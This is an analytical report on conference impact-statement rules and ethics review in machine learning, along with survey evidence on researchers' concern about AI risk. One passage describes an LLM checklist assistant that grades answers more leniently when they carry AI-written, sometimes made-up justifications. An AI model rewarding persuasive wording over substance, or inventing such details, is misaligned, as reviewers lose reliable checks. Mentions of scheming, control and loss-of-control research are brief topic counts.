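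In a 2026 ICML position paper, Edward Chang argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a layer of software that coordinates the patterns language models have learned. The opponents he puts first, in the abstract, are critics who dismiss language models as a dead end for AGI. Answering them would satisfy ICML's rule, since they are credible and directly oppose his view. A safety critic would raise a different objection, about what happens if his approach succeeds.

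Sherry Yang proposes training AI agents inside world models, which are learned simulations of how an environment responds to actions. The obstacle she identifies is the time and money an agent uses when it learns by running robots or scientific experiments. One of her intended uses is machine-learning engineering. Her abstract doesn't mention the objection that cheaper training for such agents could speed up the automation of AI research.

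Vincent Herrmann and Jürgen Schmidhuber want open-ended systems to judge for themselves which problems are worth exploring. They call for a move beyond "human-in-the-loop filtering or data creation", in which people select or produce what the system learns from. Hughes and colleagues had suggested keeping people in the loop as one possible way to guide open-ended systems, so a safety critic could ask what would replace that guidance. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's abstract presents the change as removing a bottleneck and does not address this question.

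Liangwei Yang and colleagues answer a security objection in their abstract. They want companies to let customers steer language models with vector prompts, which are lists of numbers used in place of written instructions. They argue that this need not fundamentally increase the risk of leaking the model if attackers can only send inputs and observe outputs. This reply is specific and states the condition it depends on, but it addresses only harm to the company that owns the model. A critic could still ask whether vector prompts would make it easier to get around the model's refusals.

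These papers all fall under ICML's 2026 rule, so their authors may answer further objections in the body of the paper. An abstract has room for only one or two opposing views, so leaving safety out of it does not show that the authors ignored the subject. Still, three of the four abstracts present the obstacles to a capability as technical or economic, which suggests that authors can easily find a credible opposing view without discussing danger.

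### How safety-minded authors treat the case for capability

Authors who argue for caution can be just as selective. In another abstract on the 2026 list, Ted Fujimoto and his co-author Benz argue that AI researchers should lead efforts to control military AI. The rival view they mention comes from researchers who focus on the long-term dangers of superintelligence. The abstract does not give the case of more direct opponents, who favour military AI and could argue that it deters attacks or makes weapons more precise.

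*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues, in contrast, for putting safety before deployment of the systems that Hughes and colleagues favour. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) credits a version presented at ICML 2026 to Ivaxi Sheth, Jan Wehner and colleagues. In the 2025 version's impact statement, they concede that prioritising safety "might slow down the progress" of open-ended AI. They reply that developers should build safety in from the start to avoid risks, and that doing so would allow wider beneficial use.

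The concession is candid, but the statement does not describe the harm a delay would cause. Hughes and colleagues expect open-ended AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs. To make the strongest case for delay, Sheth and colleagues would have to consider, for example, patients who would die because a treatment arrived two years later, and explain why the delay was still worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues, in turn, accept that the dangers are serious but don't compare them with the benefits of going ahead.

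Sheth and colleagues took one useful precaution against a strawman by discussing their paper with Joel Lehman, a prominent researcher on open-endedness, whom they thank. His help doesn't imply that he agrees, but someone who works in a field can point out when critics have misdescribed it.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want researchers to understand the risks before anyone deploys a powerful open-ended system. Sheth and colleagues are willing to accept slower progress on more capable systems while the safety problems remain unsolved. Hughes and colleagues want safety and capabilities research to advance together, but do not say what should happen if safety falls behind.

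## Whether the requirements changed what authors write or do

A conference can require authors to write about harm, or to answer an opponent, without changing their research. Its rules could lead authors to write more about harm, write about it more carefully, change the paper or choose different projects. Someone worried about capabilities research would care most about the choice of projects, but there is far more evidence on how much authors write. Nearly all of that evidence covers machine learning or language technology in general, so the effect on capabilities papers could be larger or smaller.

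### More text

Papers seldom discussed harm before NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement in 2020. Ashurst and colleagues found an attempt at one in 1,713 of the 1,898 papers accepted that year (90%). NeurIPS made the statement optional in 2021, and Liu and colleagues found one in only 768 of that year's papers (32.9%).

Counting errors can't explain the drop. Even if Liu and colleagues missed about 340 statements, the most their check allows for, the share for 2021 would be only 47%.

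The comparison suggests that the requirement led authors to write a lot that they would not have volunteered. The comparison isn't a controlled test, though, because NeurIPS changed several rules at once. In 2021 a statement in the main text took space from the results, and about a fifth of authors who wrote a statement put it only in an appendix. NeurIPS also stopped asking about benefits, so authors who foresaw only good effects had less reason to write anything. The new checklist, however, encouraged statements, because every author had to say whether the paper discussed negative impacts. The figures therefore compare a strong requirement with a weak one, and removing the requirement entirely could have a larger effect.

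NeurIPS could properly test whether requiring a statement changes what authors write or do. It could require one from a random half of authors, make it optional for the rest, and apply the same page limit to everyone. It has experimented on its own review process before. In 2021 it sent 882 papers to two independent committees to see how often they would agree.

### Better text

Nobody appears to have scored the quality of statements before and after a rule change. The best recent evidence shows how carefully authors answer a required question about risk, but not whether the question improved their writing.

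*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the checklists that authors submitted for 3,214 papers at the EMNLP 2025 conference. Of these papers, 1,809 were in the main track and 1,405 were in Findings, a companion track for papers with a narrower contribution or less thorough tests. The study gives the total as 3,124 in one place, but this must be a slip, since it reports 73,922 answers, which is exactly 23 for each of 3,214 papers.

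The study's main finding is that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Only 223 authors, or 12% of the main track, answered "no" when asked whether they had discussed potential risks, so the other 41% or so must have answered "not applicable". An author who answers "no" admits to leaving out the discussion but doesn't claim that the work has no risks. "Not applicable" is closer to a dismissal. It is also the easier answer, because authors only have to justify a "no".

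Jinnath and Zhao found that some of the 47% who answered yes pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. They did not count these cases, so 47% is an upper limit on the share who discussed risks.

Across the whole checklist, 44.9% of the 2,074 explanations for "no" answers were either empty or no longer than ten words. On the risk question, 17.1% of the 223 "no" answers had an empty explanation, which is about 38 papers, or 2% of the main track. Authors who answered no to the question about reporting their use of AI assistants left the explanation empty only 3.1% of the time.

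Word count is a crude measure of quality. One of the study's own examples of a proper explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would count as too brief. The share of poor explanations could therefore be well below 44.9%, although some longer ones may also be poor.

The study also gives two figures for the share of checklists with contradictory answers, 6% in the abstract and 15.5% in the results. The higher figure is more reliable because it matches the count of 281 papers out of 1,809. Typically, authors reported that they had not used or created any data, code or models, then reported that they had documented them. The contradictions show that many authors filled in the form carelessly, but none involved the question on risk, so they are weak evidence of how those authors think about harm.

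Authors may also answer yes to improve their chances of acceptance. Jinnath and Zhao cite Ian Magnusson and colleagues, who found that among 10,405 submissions, those with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This may be because better papers have more to report, but an author who knows about the pattern has a reason to avoid answering no.

### Changed papers: the 2020 ethics review

Authors can satisfy a checklist without changing anything else. Ethics reviewers can request further changes, so their reviews are the best evidence of changes to papers.

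Sources disagree about whether NeurIPS could reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. Liu and colleagues write that it could not, and that it gained this power in 2021. The program chairs' own account, reproduced at length in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), contradicts them. The chairs had recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed only flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers qualified. The chairs rejected four of them "because of ethical considerations" and accepted seven on conditions, and the other two presumably needed no changes. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections on ethical grounds.

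NeurIPS could therefore reject a paper for ethical problems in 2020, and it rejected four on those grounds. The confusion probably comes from a narrower rule. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) explains that NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement.

The seven conditional acceptances are the clearest cases of the process changing papers. Some authors had to revise their impact statements thoroughly to explain risks and mitigations. Others had to alter the research, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

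### Changed papers: 2021 and later

In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, whatever its technical merit. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight met the conditions. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time. The separate track for datasets and benchmarks rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

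Of the 96 ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues could read, 64 (66.7%) recommended adding something, such as a discussion of misuse or more documentation, and only six (6.3%) recommended removing something. One reviewer wanted the authors to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another objected to 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. The paper's authors agreed to replace it and said they had used it only because an earlier paper had.

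Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews, and in each case were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. This probably overstates how cooperative authors were overall, because the public reviews come mainly from accepted papers. Across all 452 ethics reviews that year, authors replied to only 31%. The replies were also only promises, and the conference checked them only when it had accepted a paper conditionally. Comparing the submitted and final versions of these papers would show how many authors kept their promises.

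Luck played a large part in which papers received an ethics review at all. Among the 882 papers that two committees assessed, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were in both groups. The committees agreed on 843 papers, or 95.6%, mostly because neither flagged them. They would have agreed on 95.0% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore

κ = (0.956 − 0.950) / (1 − 0.950) ≈ 0.11

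on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give, ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other on about 26% of the papers with two ethics reviews. Both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39%, and neither did in 35%.

These problems may be worse for capabilities research. Late in the process, the chairs searched submissions for keywords and found papers on generating faces or voices that no technical reviewer had flagged. Reviewers could choose from seven categories of concern, including privacy, bias and harmful applications, but none specifically covered loss of control over AI systems. A reviewer with that concern would have had to file it under potential applications and impact.

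Reviewers have flagged many more papers since then, as the table shows. The 2021 row covers only the main track, while later rows also include datasets and benchmarks.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

Different chairs reported different counts of flagged papers for NeurIPS 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 419 in the main track and 81 in datasets and benchmarks. NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 for the same year and tracks, without explaining the difference.

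Many of the flags were mistakes. In 2022, reviewers gave no category of concern for 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track, and the ethics chairs found no apparent problem in 103 of those. In the datasets and benchmarks track, they confirmed problems in 31 of 81 papers. They considered four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to the track's chairs. That year, participants were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

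Reviewers flag more papers when authors behave worse, but also when reviewers are more alert or the form makes flagging easier, so a change in the flag rate does not by itself show that authors changed their behavior. The 2023 chairs took the lower flag rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the rate rose to its highest level the next year, according to NeurIPS (2024). Changes to the form also affect the figures for particular concerns. Flags for bias in the main track rose from 47 to 122 in 2023, when NeurIPS began requiring reviewers to name at least one concern. The year before, reviewers had named no concern for 80 flagged papers.

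Conferences on language technology also reject few papers on ethical grounds. At NAACL 2021, technical reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions (8%) to the ethics committee (NAACL, 2021). The conference accepted six papers after they met its conditions and rejected one. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. The committee found major issues in 27 and recommended rejecting four.

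Ethics review has therefore led some authors to change their papers, usually by adding a discussion and occasionally by removing data or experiments. It is hard to credit the impact statement or the checklist with these changes, because a reviewer can flag a paper that has neither. Bengio and colleagues found that the references authors gave in their checklists were not enough for ethics reviewers, who often had to read the whole paper.

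### Changed research choices

An impact statement usually comes too late to affect the project it describes. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors have finished their research by the time they submit a paper, whereas an institutional ethics board or a funder can intervene before the research begins. Writing a statement could still influence an author's next project, and expecting to write one could discourage someone from starting a project that would be embarrassing to defend.

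There is very little direct evidence that the requirements changed what authors write or do. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed NeurIPS authors about the new requirement. According to Ashurst and colleagues, some of those who supported it found thinking about broader impact more valuable than the written statement, and 16% of respondents sought outside help. Consulting an ethicist may lead an author to choose different research, but neither finding shows that this happened.

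The most promising evidence is indirect. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for setting up internal ethics reviews. These reviews help decide which projects to approve, so they happen early enough to change a project. But the claim comes from people who ran the NeurIPS process, and the three institutions might have set up reviews anyway.

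Stanford's version required researchers to discuss their project's risks to society with a panel before they could receive a grant. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) reported that, in a first year with 41 proposals, 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt the process had influenced their project's design. Researchers may exaggerate this influence to please their funders, and a changed design is not necessarily safer. Still, no comparable figure exists for conference statements.

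Asking researchers about risks early doesn't always lead them to consider wider effects. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British pilot that required nanoscience grant applicants to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. Those who considered wider effects had brought in specialists from other fields. The Stanford researchers had a panel to talk to, which may partly explain the difference.

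In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the NAACL 2021 program chairs also recommended doing as much ethics review as possible before submission. They called the review highly valuable but very difficult to do well in its current form.

A convincing study would have to follow projects from the start, because published papers can't show which projects researchers abandoned. A funder or a group of laboratories could ask a random half of teams to write an impact statement when they propose a project, and the other half to write it when they submit the paper. Assessors who didn't know which group a team was in would then record whether it had dropped the project, changed its aim or restricted what it released.

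If an early statement raised the share of teams making such a change from 2% to 4%, the study would need about 1,140 projects in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No single laboratory has that many projects, but NeurIPS receives several times as many submissions each year.

An easier option is to use the fact that ethics flags depend partly on luck. When two similar papers differ mainly in whether a reviewer flagged them, a study could compare what their authors did next. This would test the effect of an ethics review rather than of a statement, and only for researchers who had already finished a paper.

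### The predictions of Prunkl and colleagues

Before anyone had analysed the final 2020 statements, Prunkl and colleagues predicted four benefits and six risks. Ashurst and colleagues later compared some of these predictions with the statements. They found signs of two benefits, reflection and coordination, and of two risks, poor quality and the trivialisation of ethics. Carolyn Ashurst worked on both papers, so the comparison was not independent. The table scores all ten predictions using both this comparison and the later evidence.

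| Prediction | What would happen | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: anticipation | Authors identify risks that others would have missed or noticed later | Some specific warnings, but no known case of early action because of one | Not shown |
| Benefit: action | Researchers, companies or governments respond to the risks | Five of 231 statements from 2021 describe a mitigation already carried out; ethics reviewers got some datasets replaced | Weak |
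| Benefit: reflection | Authors think about effects they would have ignored | 90% attempted a statement in 2020; some valued the exercise | Partly right |
| Benefit: coordination | Statements reveal shared concerns and lead to work with other fields | Common themes are visible; 16% of surveyed authors sought outside help | Partly right |
| Risk: poor quality | Statements are uninformative or biased | Many very short statements; many empty or brief checklist explanations | Right |
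| Risk: trivialisation | Researchers come to think a short statement can cover the consequences | Short statements are consistent with this but have other explanations | Possible |
| Risk: negative attitudes | Researchers resent the task | Complaints on social media; the 2021 chairs cited authors' wish for flexibility | Partly right |
| Risk: false security | Readers trust reassurances too much | No test | Unknown |
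| Risk: unintended signals | Authors see ethics as an afterthought, or as a job for individuals alone | Many authors treat the checklist as a formality | Plausible |
| Risk: polarisation | The research community splits over the issue | No measurement | Unknown |

The best-supported benefits are those that authors can achieve just by thinking and writing. There is much weaker evidence that anyone acts differently afterwards. Among the risks, a false sense of security among readers is harder to observe than poor quality, which is visible in the text, but that does not make it less likely.

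Researchers could test for false security fairly easily by showing people the same paper with and without a reassuring statement and asking how dangerous they think the work is. If the statement made people less worried without giving them new facts, the prediction would be right. That would be a serious drawback of the requirement, because the authors most eager to reassure readers may include some with the most to hide.

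Trivialisation is also hard to judge from the length of a statement. Prunkl and colleagues worried that authors would believe they could fully anticipate the consequences of their work in a paragraph. An author who writes two sentences may believe this, or may think the task is impossible and want to finish it quickly.

### Help from AI

Authors can now get an AI system to check or write their answers. In 2024 NeurIPS offered volunteers an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors used it 234 times on 184 papers. Only the authors saw its comments, so reviewers could not hold them against a paper.

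In a survey afterwards, about 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or checklist. The survey drew only 78 responses, all from volunteers. Of these, 35 described specific changes they planned to make. The most common, mentioned by 14 authors, was to give fuller explanations in the checklist. Six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. The main complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate or too strict. It recommended improvements to at least eight of the 15 answers in every submission.

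Goldberg and colleagues compared the checklists in 40 cases where authors submitted the same paper twice. In 22 cases, the authors changed at least one answer. More than half of the explanations that authors revised became at least twice as long. The result most relevant to safety objections is that three changed their answer on societal impacts from "not applicable" to "yes". They may have added a discussion of harm to the paper, or they may have decided that a sentence already there was enough.

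Goldberg and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how many authors would have made the same changes without the assistant. They also found that the assistant judged answers more leniently after they used AI to rewrite the explanations, sometimes with made-up justifications, even though the papers had not improved. A conference that used such a tool to enforce its checklist would reward authors for persuasive wording.

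The spread of AI writing also undermines one of Jinnath and Zhao's proposals, a minimum word count for explanations. In 2020, a minimum might have forced authors to think for a few minutes, but they can now produce 200 fluent words on a paper's risks in seconds without reading them. Length was always a poor guide to quality, and it is becoming useless even as weak evidence of effort.

Nobody knows how many recent statements AI has written. Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that, by January 2024, authors had used language models to substantially modify 17.5% of abstracts in computer science preprints. The share is very likely higher now, and authors may be more willing to let a model write a section they regard as a formality than the abstract that advertises their results. Differences between statements from 2020 and later ones will therefore partly reflect the change in writing tools.

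A statement written by AI can still be true and useful. If a language model generates a warning that a voice generator could help fraudsters, and the authors agree with it, readers learn as much about the risk as if the authors had thought of it. The authors are equally responsible for the claim, since they submitted it under their names. But the statement is much less useful to someone studying researchers' attitudes, because it doesn't show that the authors thought about the danger themselves.

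Authors may report that they tested their model for a particular misuse, removed part of the training data or delayed a release. An AI system can invent such details, but they remain informative because readers can often check them against the paper's results or the released files. Conferences that want to know whether their rules affect research could ask for these details instead of a general discussion, and ethics reviewers could verify a random sample.

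## What the texts show about the field's norms

A conference can require authors to write about harm, but whether they feel they owe anyone an explanation depends on the norms of their field. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave. Others enforce it by approving of those who meet it or penalising those who don't, sometimes with nothing harsher than an unenthusiastic review. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri adds that people follow a social norm partly because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same.

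Ordinary features of a research paper show how a norm differs from a habit, a rule and a private belief. Authors compare a new method with earlier ones because reviewers complain if they don't, so the comparison is a norm. Many authors put a diagram on the first page, but nobody minds if it is missing, so putting one there is a habit. The page limit is a rule because the conference organisers wrote it down and enforce it. An author's opinion that her own method is dull is a private belief, which she will probably leave out of the paper.

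A conference can require something that researchers don't yet treat as a strong norm. NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement in 2020, but about 9% of submissions lacked one, according to program chairs' figures cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues. The conference enforced the requirement only for the final versions of accepted papers. An author who left out a comparison with earlier methods would probably have had more trouble in peer review.

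### What a published passage can reveal

Norms are harder to study than habits or rules because the evidence lies in how other people react. A researcher can study habits by counting passages, and rules by comparing the passages with the instructions. A hundred papers that never mention harm show that their authors didn't expect reviewers to demand it, but not that reviewers would have objected to a paragraph on misuse.

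Published passages are weakest as evidence of what researchers privately believe. Authors write for reviewers, and those who work at companies may also write for their employers. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had asked its researchers in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. A paper with ten authors has only one impact statement, which may express what all ten could accept or what one of them wrote just before the deadline.

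### What influential papers valued before 2020

The best evidence of the field's norms before the NeurIPS requirement comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), a study of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane and colleagues reasoned that authors write conference papers to win the approval of reviewers from their own community, so the papers reveal what authors think that community values. The study is therefore better evidence of norms than of what authors privately cared about.

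Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded every quality the authors presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of papers, generalisation (whether a method works beyond the examples it learned from) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

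Of the 100 papers, one discussed a possible negative effect, another only mentioned one, and the rest did neither. Pairs of researchers independently coded 40% of the papers and agreed well about harm and social benefit, so careless coding is unlikely to explain such an extreme result.

Birhane and colleagues chose the papers for their influence, so the 98% figure is not an estimate for all papers of the time. They could also have missed a warning in the middle of a paper. They did not separate capabilities papers from the rest, but papers that emphasise performance and efficiency are close to the definition of capabilities research. This sample is therefore probably closer to capabilities research than a random sample of impact statements would be.

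In 68 of the papers, the authors also mentioned no social need. This weakens the complaint by Hecht and colleagues that computer scientists routinely promise social benefits, at least for the most influential machine learning papers. The complaint does fit the other 32 papers, whose authors mentioned a social need and, in at least 30 cases, no possible harm.

Birhane and colleagues also list familiar ways of presenting machine learning as neutral, such as claiming that long-term effects are too hard to predict or that social effects are outside researchers' expertise. They observe that people rarely argue in print that the field is neutral. Authors have little reason to defend an assumption that their reviewers share. Some of the replies in impact statements from 2020 may therefore be old assumptions that authors had never needed to write down.

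### What researchers say outside their papers

Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers in 2020, of whom 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. One respondent wrote of the impact statement, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Most of the 37 had spent less than two hours on theirs, and more than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements completely.

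The respondents were volunteers who found the survey through social media, mailing lists and similar channels, so the exact percentages mean little. Their beliefs about reviewers matter more here, because a norm needs approval for following it or penalties for breaking it. If most authors expected neither, the requirement produced text without creating much of a norm.

Company researchers described stronger pressures, some of which discouraged them from talking about harm. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 people, nearly all at technology companies, in the summer of 2023 for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. One junior researcher had thought about how people, especially those under 18, could misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but kept quiet so as not to be "a buzz killer" in front of an excited manager. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged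 the remaining staff from raising possible harms with their managers. These researchers' fear of a penalty for speaking up suggests a norm against it in their workplaces, but 25 interviews are too few to establish how common that norm is.

Surveys of AI researchers' opinions appear to conflict. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

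A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, and the responses sound much calmer. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that answers to an open question about researchers' biggest worries did not fit the image of a field preoccupied with existential threats.

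The two sets of answers can both be right. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5%, expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry most about disinformation because she sees it every day. But the wording of a question can also suggest an idea to the person answering. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI was an existential risk.

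In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that four versions of the question produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. This is a good answer to the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but it doesn't deal with people who, like Dietterich, read the questions and declined. Only around 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, and if sceptics were more likely to refuse, the true median is lower. Self-selection can matter a great deal. When organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard put a similar question to the audience, the average answer was 50.5%.

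Researchers at the leading companies have since voiced concern much more openly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both of whom lead work on making models more capable. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

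Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported Coxon's warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of its race. According to Common Dreams, Coxon also said that many colleagues privately fear superhuman AI systems could kill everyone within the decade. This is weak evidence of how common the fear is, because it is one person's account of what others think and Coxon had just left in protest. Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

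Researchers therefore seem to express more concern outside their papers than in them, especially about loss of control, which was rare in the impact statements analysed so far. As with the survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues, part of the gap may come from comparing older statements about single papers with newer opinions about the whole field.

More than a thousand researchers have publicly named the danger in a joint statement addressed to a government, so "private concern" is a misleading term for their views. A search of the signatories' recent publications would show whether they also name it in their papers, but nobody appears to have done one.

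John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people share a view, know that others share it, and know that the others know this too. Without common knowledge, a norm can survive even when few people privately support it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they themselves were. AI researchers could similarly misjudge how reviewers would react to a frank paragraph on loss of control. A survey could test this by asking researchers how worried they are and how worried they think their reviewers are.

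### Which dangers are respectable to name

AI safety has become a respectable subject for a conference paper. In 2019, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted nine safety papers, or 0.3% of all their papers. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3%. These figures come from a language model that sorted 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract. Some borderline papers may be misclassified, but such errors are unlikely to explain a 25-fold rise in the share.

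These conferences reject most submissions, so acceptance is a form of approval. The growth also came mainly from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a known connection to such an organisation or funder, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Evidently, many researchers without such connections correctly expected reviewers to take the subject seriously.

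The safety papers still cover some dangers much more often than others. Between 2019 and 2026, 73% of them were about interpretability (finding out how a model works inside), training models to behave as intended, resistance to adversarial inputs, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, nine about controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and three about biological risk. These counts exaggerate the contrast because each paper went into only one category, so a paper on control could be counted under monitoring or oversight. Even so, a danger seems easier to publish on once researchers turn it into a technical problem with a measurable result.

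A large number of safety papers doesn't show that capabilities researchers have become more candid about their own work. Those researchers may even feel less need to discuss danger now that other people specialise in it.

Specialists in the dangers of AI disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers drawn from an earlier collection and from the publications of laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more on preventing risks from growing capabilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both groups.

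Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how the AI safety and AI ethics communities each judge whose work is legitimate, for instance by deciding who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. Ethics researchers may find a paper about extinction speculative, and safety researchers may think that a paper only about biased data misses the larger danger. Bias and privacy were among the most common subjects in the 2020 statements. They are probably the safer choice because authors can cite documented cases, whereas loss of control was harder to document at the time.

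They also describe a "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side acknowledges the other's concerns without changing its own work. An impact statement suits this arrangement because an author can mention a respectable concern in one sentence, satisfy the reviewers and continue the work unchanged.

None of this shows whether naming a particular danger hurts an author. A conference could test this by giving reviewers versions of the same paper with a paragraph on bias, a paragraph on loss of control, or neither, and comparing their scores. Lower scores for one version would be direct evidence of a norm against it.

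### Four explanations of thin replies

Authors may write thin replies to safety objections because they don't care, don't know how to write better ones, have nothing to gain from better ones, or believe their work is harmless. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Indifference | Authors put little effort into the reply and show no more concern elsewhere |
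| Lack of skill | Authors misunderstand the question, and do better with examples or help |
| Lack of incentive | Authors write more when reviewers insist, and some stay silent about harms they have noticed |
| Sincere belief | Authors give the same answer in private, and replies are thinnest where harm is hardest to trace |

Indifference could explain why authors spent little time on their statements in 2020, and why one respondent admitted to not being "particularly rigorous about it". But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many authors may see the statement as paperwork without being indifferent to harm.

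The evidence for a lack of skill is better. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% of respondents said examples would have helped them, and some felt unqualified to discuss broader impact. Deng and colleagues found that 23 of their 25 interviewees, including some who worked on responsible AI, confused the effects of research on society with the proper conduct of research, such as protecting participants' privacy.

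Almost half of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents, however, did not find the statement challenging, and 16 of the 37 submitters were confident that theirs was adequate. But people can find a question easy because they misunderstand it. For example, an author who thinks "impact" means the treatment of experimental subjects can quickly and truthfully report that there were no impacts.

A lack of incentive explains more of the variation over time. DeepSeek's researchers discussed misuse of R1 only after Nature's reviewers asked for more information about safety. The researchers and the model were the same, so neither a new skill nor a new belief is likely to account for most of the change. NeurIPS authors also wrote far fewer impact statements once the conference stopped requiring them. In the interviews, the researcher with the face-swapping algorithm had noticed a danger and said nothing,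 as this explanation also predicts. Abuhamad and Rheault found that most respondents who spent less than an hour on their statement had their papers accepted, so extra effort had no obvious reward.

Sincere belief explains well why theorists opted out in 2020 so much more often than researchers working on applications. Incentives can't easily explain it, since both groups faced the same rule and the same reviewers. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on faster computer graphics, saw no need to consider society because other researchers, not customers, would use the results. Deng and colleagues promised anonymity, so the interviewee had little to gain by pretending.

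A sincere belief may still be poorly examined. A computational biologist in the same study could think of only one possible harm, biological weapons, and was confident that the government would notice anyone making them. A researcher at a financial technology company relied on its lawyers and security engineers. When they worked through a structured form with the interviewers, both researchers identified ways people could accidentally misuse their work and agreed that these were worth considering. They had been confident partly because no one had asked them the right questions before.

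The 2025 survey of experts likewise found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might seek the same means, such as money or computing power. Ignorance may have made the least informed less concerned, or they may have seen no reason to read about a risk they already considered remote.

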